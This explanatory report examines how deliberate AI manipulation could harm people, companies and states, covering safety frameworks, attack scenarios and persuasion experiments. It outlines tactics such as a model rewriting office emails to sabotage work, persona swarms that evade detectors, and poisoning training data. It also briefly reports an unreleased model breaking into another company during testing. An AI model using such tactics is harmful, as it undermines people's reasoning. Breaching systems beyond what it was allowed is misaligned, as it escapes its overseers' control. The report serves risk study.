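# How much damage deliberate AI manipulation could do to people, companies and states

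## What counts as deliberate AI manipulation, and how its harm is measured

Deliberate AI manipulation is the use of an AI system to bypass the reasoning of a chosen person, company or state so that they do something damaging to themselves or others. A criminal might have a chatbot court a lonely person for months and then ask for money. A fraudster might use AI to imitate an executive's voice and deceive an accounts department, and a government might have AI pose as thousands of citizens in another country's election debate. The operator is whoever directs the attempt, and the target is the person, company or state that the operator means to harm or use. Most of the research studies large language models, which are programs that produce text and can hold a conversation. Conversation is useful to manipulators because, unlike a leaflet, it can adapt to the person at the other end.

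### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion is any influence meant to change what someone believes or does, and it includes honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as persuasion that works by circumventing or weakening the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, and nudging, which changes how choices are laid out, are related to manipulation but distinct from it.

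Suppose an operator wants someone to buy a food supplement. A chatbot that presents the trial results and lets the buyer weigh them is persuading honestly. If it plays on the buyer's fear of illness until they stop weighing the evidence, it is manipulating them, and if it invents a trial, it is deceiving them. A threat to publish the buyer's medical records would be coercion, and an order form with a pre-ticked box would be a nudge. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, illustrates the main distinction, between honest persuasion and manipulation, with a similar pair of cases in which one model gives facts for a healthcare decision and another uses fear to push someone into a bad one.

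Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done by bypassing someone's reasoning, and on their account every manipulation involves it, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt also changes what the target believes or does, and that change goes against the target's own interest. If a chatbot frightens a patient into taking a medicine the patient really needs, the patient suffers process harm but no outcome harm.

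They also measure process harm by counting the manipulative cues in the model's messages, which they call propensity, and outcome harm by how far people's beliefs and behaviour move, which they call efficacy. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a model that uses many manipulative cues is not necessarily dangerous. Process harm is still worth recording because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release. Outcome harm matters more for estimating how much damage manipulation could do, and it has to include losses to people and organisations other than the target. For example, an employee tricked into paying a false invoice may lose nothing personally while the employer loses a great deal.

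### What "weapons-grade" means

The phrase "weapons-grade" was used earlier in the affair over Cambridge Analytica, a political campaigning firm that operated between 2013 and 2018. Its parent, SCL Group, had run information operations around the world since the early 1990s, according to *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023), an Australian case study. On 17 April 2018, Brittany Kaiser appeared before the British Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, whose *Oral evidence* (2018) lists her as the firm's former director of program development. According to the news site DIGIT, Kaiser told members that "the methodology was considered a weapon, weapons-grade communications tactics". She said the firm therefore had to tell the British government before using the method in another country, but that by 2015 the technique no longer had an export designation.

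On this account the phrase described how officials classed a product for export, which is no evidence of how many votes the product moved. Wylie (2018), a former employee who became a whistleblower, used similar language when he told the US Senate that the political strategist Steve Bannon had engaged SCL to build an "arsenal of informational weapons". Wylie's *Supplementary written evidence* to the British Parliament describes the method as collecting information about the target, finding its mental vulnerabilities, and exploiting them to provoke behaviour that suits the operation. Emma Briant, an academic who also submitted a report to the Senate, warned that "fetishizing their specific technology will only promote its power", and attributed the firm's power to its willingness to mislead, to target vulnerable people, and to hack and entrap.

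That warning is a good reason to use the phrase "weapons-grade manipulation" sparingly. Here it is a figure of speech for manipulation that an operator tailors to its target in order to do serious damage. The operator might know about a bereavement, which manager approves urgent payments, or which quarrel already divides a country. "Weapons-grade" doesn't refer to a technical scale, and an attempt can meet this definition even if it fails completely.

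Requiring intent excludes many troubling cases. For example, a chatbot may feed a user's delusion because its training rewarded agreeable answers. The result can be terrible, but nobody aimed the chatbot at that user. Such accidents give some idea of how far a conversation can move a vulnerable person, but they are poor evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. Manipulation can still be deliberate when the operator lets the model choose the tactics. In one arm of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, but otherwise let it decide how to proceed. In another, they told it which manipulative cues to use. An operator could do either. The operator could also be an AI system pursuing its own aims, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has separate safeguards for that possibility and for malicious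 users.

### When the harm counts as severe

Developers and lawmakers have set quite different thresholds for how bad manipulation must be before it triggers special duties.

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" as points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. It introduced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current wording, in version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in its exchanges with people in settings the company has identified as high-stakes, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale". Additional harm is measured against a world without generative AI, so fraud and propaganda that would have happened anyway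 do not count.

Before Google DeepMind releases such a model to outsiders, it requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It does not recommend costlier security, on the grounds that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. Both reasons apply better to a propaganda campaign than to a fraud completed in an afternoon. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. The same version adds a lower tier for chemical and biological weapons, covering harm that is significant but not severe, and has no such tier for manipulation yet.

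European law starts from the practice rather than the model's capability. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". A manipulative conversation that leaves its target no worse off therefore falls outside the ban, even though it does process harm. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the Act, is voluntary and meant for developers of large models. It treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk (a risk of harm to a whole society), alongside cyberattack, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign the code commit to assessing and reducing these risks.

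OpenAI went the other way in 2025. OpenAI's original framework had tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. The revision of April 2025 removed it, at a time when the company's recent models had already reached "medium" on its persuasion scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revised text reserves the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. To earn tracking, a risk also has to meet five criteria:

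- someone can identify a plausible causal path from the capability to the harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe in the sense just given;
- the outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI argued that many of the problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, though it did not discuss each criterion in turn. The last two look hardest for persuasion to meet, because propagandists and confidence tricksters already succeeded in 2021, and a public that believes something false can, at least in principle, learn better. The second point is weaker for individual victims, who may be dead or bankrupt before anyone corrects the record. OpenAI said it would address persuasion by other means,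 including limits on political campaigning with its products, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected more bluntly that persuasion had not even become a "research category", the company's label for risks that need more study. He argued that a developer who defends only against attacks it can describe in detail is bound to fail. Part of the disagreement is that OpenAI wanted a demonstrable route to mass harm before committing to tests and safeguards, while Mowshowitz wanted the category kept open because such routes are hard to foresee.

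OpenAI has since restored the category in part, to comply with the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company complies with the EU Code and a Californian statute on frontier AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The threshold for harm is also much lower, since systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It has no graded tiers for manipulation, and it prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

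In August 2026 OpenAI also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, for reasons related to hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one forthcoming model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability and that an unreleased model had broken into another company during testing. In October OpenAI revised its Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI now lists human agency among five core values and asks models to help users make their own decisions. The company acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow the new text.

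Which harms count depends heavily on the threshold. A manipulated payment of $2 billion would meet the threshold in OpenAI's legal document but fall far below the one in its Preparedness Framework. A scheme that takes $5,000 from each of a million people would take $5 billion in total, yet it might meet neither threshold, because the lower one applies to a single incident and it is unclear whether a million small thefts count as one.

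### From attempt to damage

To compare cases as different as these, it helps to break the damage into parts:

**damage = number targeted × reach × effect × persistence × damage per success**

Reach is the share of intended targets who receive the attempt and engage with it. Effect is the change the attempt causes among those people, and persistence is the share of that change that remains after a stated time. Damage per success is what the operator's victims lose each time the manipulation works, in money, injuries or lives. These parts multiply, so a very small value for one can offset large values for the others. For example, a message that would sway a tenth of its readers does no damage if nobody opens it.

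How much each part matters depends on the target. An influence operation relies on targeting many people, and its effect has to last until they vote. An attack on a company may have one target and do huge damage if it succeeds, and persistence barely matters once the money has left the account. Increasing one part can also reduce another, because tailoring an attempt to one victim takes research that an operator cannot easily repeat for a million people. AI could matter most by weakening that trade-off, if it lets operators tailor attempts with little effort.

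Experiments are best at measuring effect. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment, such as a conversation with a persuasive model, or to a control group that goes without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the treatment. In a preregistered study, researchers also file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to select a favorable result later.

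Researchers usually report the difference in percentage points. If 30% of the control group and 36% of the treated group make a donation, the effect is 6 percentage points, although the donation rate is a fifth higher. For opinions, they often use a scale from 0 to 100 and report the difference in averages. An average shift of 6 points can mean that everybody moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way, and the second possibility is much more worrying when the concern is serious damage. In the formula, a shift in opinion counts as a success only once somebody acts on it.

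The choice of control group affects what a study measures. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate their view on a scale, had them talk to a model for at least five exchanges, then asked again and offered them the chance to commit to an action and put money behind it. The control group read information cards, which also favoured one side. The study therefore measured how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading does, which is probably less than the model's whole influence. It could not separate the effect of manipulation from that of honest argument, since people may change their minds for either reason. Reach was close to complete by design, because participants had signed up through crowd-working sites and had to engage. The researchers kept the damage per success trivial because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment.

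## Scenarios written by researchers and security agencies

Experiments cannot ethically cause serious damage, so researchers and security agencies also write scenarios, which are imagined accounts of an attack from the operator's first move to the final damage. The main ones describe slow "AI weapons" hidden in ordinary communication, personalised attacks on American officials and the people around them, and swarms of AI-run accounts that wear down a democracy. Each relies on at least one step that its authors did not test.

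### Slow weapons in ordinary communication

In *Killer Apps*, Feldman, Dant and Foulds (2024) argue that generative AI makes possible a new class of weapon that targets psychology, social ties and flows of information and causes no direct physical damage. It could act in milliseconds, for instance by trading shares to unsettle a market, but their main concern is pressure so gradual that the victim mistakes it for everyday life. They call such a weapon "intimate at scale", meaning that one operator could send individually tailored messages to thousands of people. This assumes that with AI, tailoring messages no longer limits how many people an operator can reach.

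They doubt the weapon would run by itself, because it might then target the citizens or leaders of the country that launched it. They imagine human operators adjusting it remotely, much as Russian military intelligence ran its X-Agent malware. These operators could do damage in three ways.

One scenario is to steer vulnerable individuals towards a harmful act. It exploits users' emotional attachment to companion chatbots, which praise them and echo their ideas, including violent ones. Feldman and colleagues point to a man convicted of planning an attack on the British royal family. Prosecutors argued that a Replika companion chatbot had reinforced his intentions when he discussed his plans with it. That effect was accidental, but the scenario assumes that an operator could produce it on purpose. The operator would have to find people already close to violence, draw them into conversation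 and keep them talking, and Feldman and colleagues do not explain how.

An AI could also do damage by misleading an organisation's leaders. Executives make decisions that are expensive to get wrong, and they care about prestige and feel social pressure. In a secretive organisation, they may also have few people to check a suspicion with.

The operator could also slow an organisation down by causing confusion. People expect offices to be muddled, so a wrong date or a pointless request looks like routine incompetence. The idea comes from the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual*, which the US Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime forerunner, wrote in 1944 to encourage people in enemy territory to do their jobs badly.

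Feldman and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they knew of no case in which anyone had done these things with malicious intent. They ran a small test of the sabotage idea with a 2023 version of GPT-4. They gave the model summaries of the manual and asked how a hidden program might disrupt an office, and it adapted the old tactics to email and software. Then they had it rewrite messages from the archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company. In one, an employee of another firm asked for documents about a power plant. The model changed names and dates, made the wording heavier and added two more requests for documents. It also rewrote short pieces of code to make them harder to understand without breaking them.

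The test showed that the model could write plausible nuisance text on request, which is probably the easiest step in the scenario. It did not measure any effect on people, since nobody had to act on the altered email and no programmer had to work with the altered code. The researchers
 give a few examples but no success rate. An alert recipient might also notice a flaw in the example email. The researchers left the subject line unchanged, so it asks about the Lincoln plant while the body discusses a plant called Washington.

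The steps before and after the writing are harder. The operator first needs hidden access to the organisation's mail or code. Sender and recipient must then never compare versions, so in the scenario the program shows the sender the original and the recipient the altered copy. One phone call about the extra documents could expose the trick. An intruder with that much access could also steal data or money straight away, so slow sabotage would appeal mainly to an operator who gains more from the target's decline than from a quick theft, such as a hostile state or perhaps a ruthless competitor.

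### A fictional company destroyed from the top

Feldman turned the attack on leaders into a short story, *Organizational Lobotomy*, which the magazine *Communications of the ACM* published in 2025. Unlike the research paper, the story follows the attack to its end.

The company, Ujao, forecasts world events. Neema builds its models, and Austin, the co-founder, charms investors and the press. After Ujao predicts a war between China and India to the day, governments take an interest and the attention overwhelms the firm. Internal messages leak. Austin tries to handle everything himself, grows paranoid, dismisses staff he distrusts and brings in new advisers, who persuade him to make changes. Neema is among those who leave. The company had relied on a varied team to interpret its models, and without them its forecasts turn into "overpriced guesswork". A radio reporter later tells Neema that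 a hidden AI program may have been altering and inventing the company's emails and chats, exploiting its leaders' weaknesses.

Feldman never identifies the operator, who targets the company by exploiting a leader's suspicion under pressure. Austin does the damage himself and has full authority to do so, so no security system would stop him. Neema recalls that Ujao had good protection against data theft. That protection would not have detected a program that changed messages without moving them, but Feldman doesn't explain how the leaked messages got past it.

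The plot also depends on a leader whom nobody can overrule, colleagues who rarely check a message in person, and a program that can predict how one man will react to what he reads. Even then, the program may not have made the difference. Neema admits that Ujao was unready for success and cannot say whether the program influenced the decision to leave, and many young companies fail without being attacked. Investigators of a real collapse would have the same difficulty identifying the cause, so a lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, though it gives no reason to think them common.

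### Threats imagined for the Secret Service and the Army

Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab ran a broader exercise, sponsored by the US Secret Service and the Army Cyber Institute. In threatcasting, a group imagines threats up to ten years ahead and then works out what could prevent them or limit the damage. *Microtargeting Unmasked*, by Lindsay, Brown and colleagues, describes a two-day workshop on microtargeting in Austin, Texas, in November 2022. Microtargeting means using personal data to write messages for very narrow groups or single individuals.

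Participants from government, the armed forces, universities and industry drew on interviews with experts and wrote more than 30 scenarios. Each follows one imagined person in one place through an attack. Nine of the 21 named participants worked for the Secret Service, which protects the president and other leaders. The organisers' questions were also about threats to soldiers, police and politicians, so these people unsurprisingly feature heavily in the answers.

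The analysts sorted the scenarios into four findings, according to the target:

- adversaries will attack prominent people in government, the armed forces and the police, or reach them through relatives, friends and colleagues;
- they will look among vulnerable populations, such as people with money troubles or political grievances, for someone to act on their behalf;
- they will wear down soldiers and federal employees with persistent attacks on their finances, loyalties and mental health;
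- they will target leading figures in business and finance, to manipulate markets or destroy trust in the financial system.

The scenario "Rescue the Children!" illustrates the danger to vulnerable populations. Unnamed adversaries who want to attack a G7 summit manipulate a former warehouse worker who has implants in his nervous system and eyes. He is a keen user of QNet, an app that seems to come from believers in QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers. The adversaries select him using the app's psychological and biological profiles, then use his implants to make him see police officers abduct a child, which never happened. He records it, posts it and vouches for it as an eyewitness. Armed QNet users converge on the summit to free the children they believe are inside, and the scenario ends in bloodshed.

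The operators exploit a belief the worker already holds and the anger that goes with it. Lindsay and colleagues call this technique reflexive control, a term from Russian military doctrine for feeding people information that leads them to choose, apparently freely, what the operator wants. The design is frightening because the worker is sincere, so questioning him would not expose him as a liar. The operators also need to deceive only one person directly before others spread the story for them.

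The implants are the most speculative part, and the plot could almost work without them. A convincing fake video might start the same rumour, although the worker would then be just one more person sharing a clip. The plot depends more on large numbers of armed people travelling to a summit because of what they saw online, and on the police failing to stop them. Joining an armed rescue takes far more effort and risk than sharing a false story, since participants could be killed or imprisoned.

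Some of these scenarios also include harms other than manipulation. In "Scandal at the Bank", state-backed hackers expose the secret online life of a bank chairman's wife, steal her identity and savings, and turn the public against her with forged recordings. After months of this she kills herself, and her husband's political career and his management of the bank's assets collapse. The forgeries deceive the public and the systems that check her identity. But the wife herself suffers theft and persecution, which can harm her without bypassing her reasoning, so counting all the damage as manipulation would overstate the danger of manipulation.

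In one scenario, an attacker fakes a school shooting with forged announcements, emergency calls and social media posts. The authors say that much of the technology for this already existed, but they class the scenario as an outlier because it did not fit a pattern with the others. Their findings therefore reflect how often ideas came up rather than how feasible they were.

The authors also list warning signs ("flags") and countermeasures ("gates"). Some of the gates are concrete, such as helping victims repair their reputations the way credit companies help victims of card fraud. The flags are harder to use. Many of them, including political polarisation, rising inequality and falling trust in institutions, would exist even if nobody carried out a microtargeting attack, so an agency can learn little from them about whether one is coming. The authors describe the process as "not definitive"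 and offer it as a starting place.

### Swarms that wear down a democracy

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) describes attacks on a whole country. Its 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human oversight. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses as they go, and can work across several platforms. The operator might be a foreign state, but the authors stress that domestic politicians and parties are now major sources of disinformation too.

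They argue that recent advances would give an operator five capabilities. One person could run a swarm of thousands of personas that coordinate with each other. The swarm could map social networks and enter the communities most open to its message. It could imitate people well enough to evade detectors that look for accounts behaving suspiciously alike. It could test huge numbers of variations on a message and keep whichever works best. It could also stay active around the clock for as long as the operator likes.

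People judge what is true or normal partly by what others seem to think, and Schroeder and colleagues describe how a swarm of AI personas might exploit this. The personas join separate communities and voice the same opinion in each community's own style, so that members believe most people hold it. Widespread agreement then becomes less useful as evidence, because people no longer form their opinions independently. The swarm also tells different groups different stories, which makes it harder for them to agree, and harasses journalists and politicians until some withdraw from public life. Ordinary users, unsure who is real, trust each other less and retreat into private groups. The personas also spread doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices. In the most extreme version, the public comes to accept "emergency" measures such as postponing an election or rejecting a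 certified result.

A slower method uses other AI systems. An operator could fill the web with fabricated text so that future language models learn from it. The authors think a pro-Kremlin network of websites called Pravda is already trying this.

They call these pathways conditional claims and list several things that might interrupt them. People may turn to smaller communities or professional news outlets, and platforms have a commercial reason to step in before too many users leave. The final step also requires a government, legislature or court to decide to postpone an election, since public doubt alone cannot do so. The same swarm could therefore do very different amounts of damage in two countries.

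The historical precedent is weak, as Schroeder and colleagues recognise. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the agency's main problem seems to have been reach, and posting more and better content would not help if the same few users saw it. The swarm would have to be much better at getting into new communities, and the paper does not show that it would be.

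They also suggest that some operators would welcome exposure, since news of a fake campaign makes people distrust real voices. That may well be right, but it makes the scenario hard to test, because a swarm could count as a success whether it stays hidden and persuades people or is exposed and confuses them.

Some of the same researchers returned to the subject in October 2026. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They set out a ladder with four levels:

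1. people use AI to write, translate or vary political messages;
2. people direct a set of AI-written personas with distinct identities;
3. AI agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision;
4. the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves.

They expect operations that combine AI and people to come before autonomous ones. AI would supply volume and translation, while people would supply local knowledge, credibility and working accounts. Their examples are Mali and Ethiopia, where language models often handle local languages badly. They cite an estimate that 36% of people in the Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Low internet use limits how many people a swarm could reach directly, although those online include the journalists and officials who shape what everyone else hears.

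The ladder is useful for checking less precise accounts. In *The New Influence War*, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard summarises the *Science* paper and concludes that the threat "is already here", based on AI-generated propaganda in recent Taiwanese and Indian elections. Generated propaganda by itself belongs on the ladder's lowest level. The institute also warns companies that swarms could attack brands and financial markets "just as easily", but gives no evidence for the comparison.

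### What the scenarios can and cannot establish

Writing a scenario forces its author to set out each step between the operator and the damage, which often makes a missing step easy to spot. Scenarios are also good for finding gaps in defences. Ujao guarded against theft but had no way to check that a message was genuine. An agency that protects an official may leave the official's family exposed, and a detector that looks for identical behaviour will miss accounts that behave differently from one another.

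These scenarios don't show how likely such attacks are. Detail makes a story more convincing, but every extra step that has to go right makes it less likely. If a hypothetical attack needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have worked, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of success. A low probability for one plot doesn't mean the overall risk is low, because an operator can try repeatedly and may have many other ways to reach the same result.

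The number of scenarios doesn't show how much damage AI manipulation could do. Thirty scenarios from one workshop don't count as thirty observations, and people asked to imagine attacks mostly imagine ones that succeed. They rarely describe an employee who phones a colleague, discovers that a message is fake and calls the security team.

None of the scenarios includes an estimate of losses in money or lives that could be compared with the thresholds AI developers use. An election postponed without violence might not count at all under a threshold based on deaths and financial losses, even though many people would consider it the worst outcome described here.

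Later evidence can still check individual steps, and some would be much easier to study than others.

| Scenario | Step that most needs evidence | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a vulnerable person | The conversation causes a violent act that would not otherwise have happened | Chat logs, court files and medical records |
| Misleading a leader | False messages lead the leader to dismiss reliable staff | Management exercises with planted messages; investigations of hacked companies |
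| Slowing an organisation | Staff lose substantial time and do not notice why | Timed office and programming tasks, with and without altered text |
| Faking an atrocity | People who believe the story travel and use force | Records of earlier hoaxes that brought crowds onto the street |
| Running a swarm | Many false voices change opinions more than one voice would, and the change lasts | Experiments that hold exposure equal; data from platforms |

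The office sabotage scenario may be the easiest to test, since volunteers could work on altered documents without being harmed. Researchers have started studying the swarm scenario with simulations. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) built small social networks, each with 12 users played by language models. The users discussed a platform policy question over six rounds. After the first round, each user saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones per round. The hostile posts came either from a single account or from four accounts making the same argument in different words.

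Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a scale from −3 to +3, they moved opinion 0.06 points further than one account among the smaller models and 0.04 points less among the larger ones, and both differences could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that extra accounts are persuasive in themselves when the amount of exposure stays the same. But the test used simulated users rather than people, and they never saw more than one hostile post at a time, so none of them faced the apparent majority that the swarm scenario depends on. A closer test would show people a discussion in which the operator controls most of the accounts, and ask them again some weeks later what they believed.

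## Experiments on how far AI changes opinions and actions

Most of these scenarios depend on an AI talking people into something, which experiments with real people can measure. Two papers from December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, reported large experiments on how AI changes political opinions. Later studies compared AI with professional persuaders and tested whether people act on what it tells them.

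### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, and the more than 91,000 conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number of individuals at more than 42,000, so many people seem to have taken part more than once.

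On average, the experimental conditions moved opinions by 9.4 points. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest effect, at 11.8 points. Conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

A model trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions by about 1.6 points more. Later training made a bigger difference. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would shift the user furthest. When they used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, a small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. They estimated that a chatbot combining everything that worked would move opinions by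 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first.

The small model's result matters for misuse because anyone can download such a model and run it without a company's safeguards. The model that picked the replies is harder to copy, because it was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which they knew how much each person's opinion had changed. A criminal group would need similar data, although a large fraud operation that records its chats and the money it takes might already have it.

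The *Nature* paper, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, studied voters around real elections. In the American part, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the average shift at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the candidate being promoted. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. For likely Harris voters who talked to the chatbot for Trump, Czarnek gave a shift of 2.3 points, but the website The Doctor Will See You Now gives 1.51.

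The effects were much larger elsewhere. The same website reports shifts of about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national votes in 2025. Vargiu and Nai also report a double-digit shift in Massachusetts, where the chatbots discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump and Harris long before the experiment, so a chatbot would have had little room to change them.

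David Rand, another of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect in the United States was not huge but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The effect is hard to convert into votes because an average shift doesn't show how many people changed sides. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding the attempt.

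### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The paper, posted in June 2026 and revised in November, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and human persuaders each tried to convince participants of positions on British policy. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

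The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The experts could research their issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The AI still beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points in the first experiment and the canvassers by 5.9 in the third. The canvassers shifted people's opinions by 6.9 points relative to the control group, and the AI's effect was nearly twice as large.

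In the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, look back over their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They also tested a restricted AI that had to write messages as short as the debaters' and wait as long before sending them. In that experiment, coached debaters and the restricted AI trailed the unrestricted AI by almost the same amount:

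| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

Getting the models to write short messages was difficult, since some kept overshooting the limit and others undershot it. The researchers therefore reset the target length every day:

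**new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)**

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. For example, if the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 59 by the halfway point, the target for the second half is 43 words.

The tie suggests that the AI had no special insight into people that the coached debaters lacked. Without restrictions, it won by writing more and faster. That could limit some kinds of misuse, because a chatbot posing as a lonely widower has to type at a believable speed. Participants did rate the restricted AI as more human, by 7.5 points out of 100. An operator impersonating someone may therefore have to give up much of the AI's advantage in each conversation, but could still use it to hold thousands of conversations at once.

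Other features of the test may have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers couldn't use their voice or manner in a typed chat. Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they tested.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers knew the cause well, since their firm had raised more than £824,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. It raised the average gift by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. The AI was thus more than three times as effective, but this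 ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If it was 11.6 pence, the AI was less than twice as effective.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 rated their opinions a second time, between 5 and 10 months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but the decline is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion.

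If a campaign changed voters' minds in January, little of that change would therefore remain by November unless the campaign kept talking to them. A fraud victim, like the donors in this experiment, would already have handed over the money before the effect wore off.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's success in both of their opinion studies to the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in a conversation, which they call information density or claim density. In the *Science* study, they gave the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a style of persuasion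 based on personal conversation.

The 2026 study gives stronger evidence because the researchers restricted the AI's output. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, nearly 12 points lower, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear remaining difference between AI and people.

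Making more claims could persuade people more for several reasons. Each claim might add a little persuasion. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, regardless of what the arguments are. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't fully separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of length and speed, because the restriction changed all three together, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

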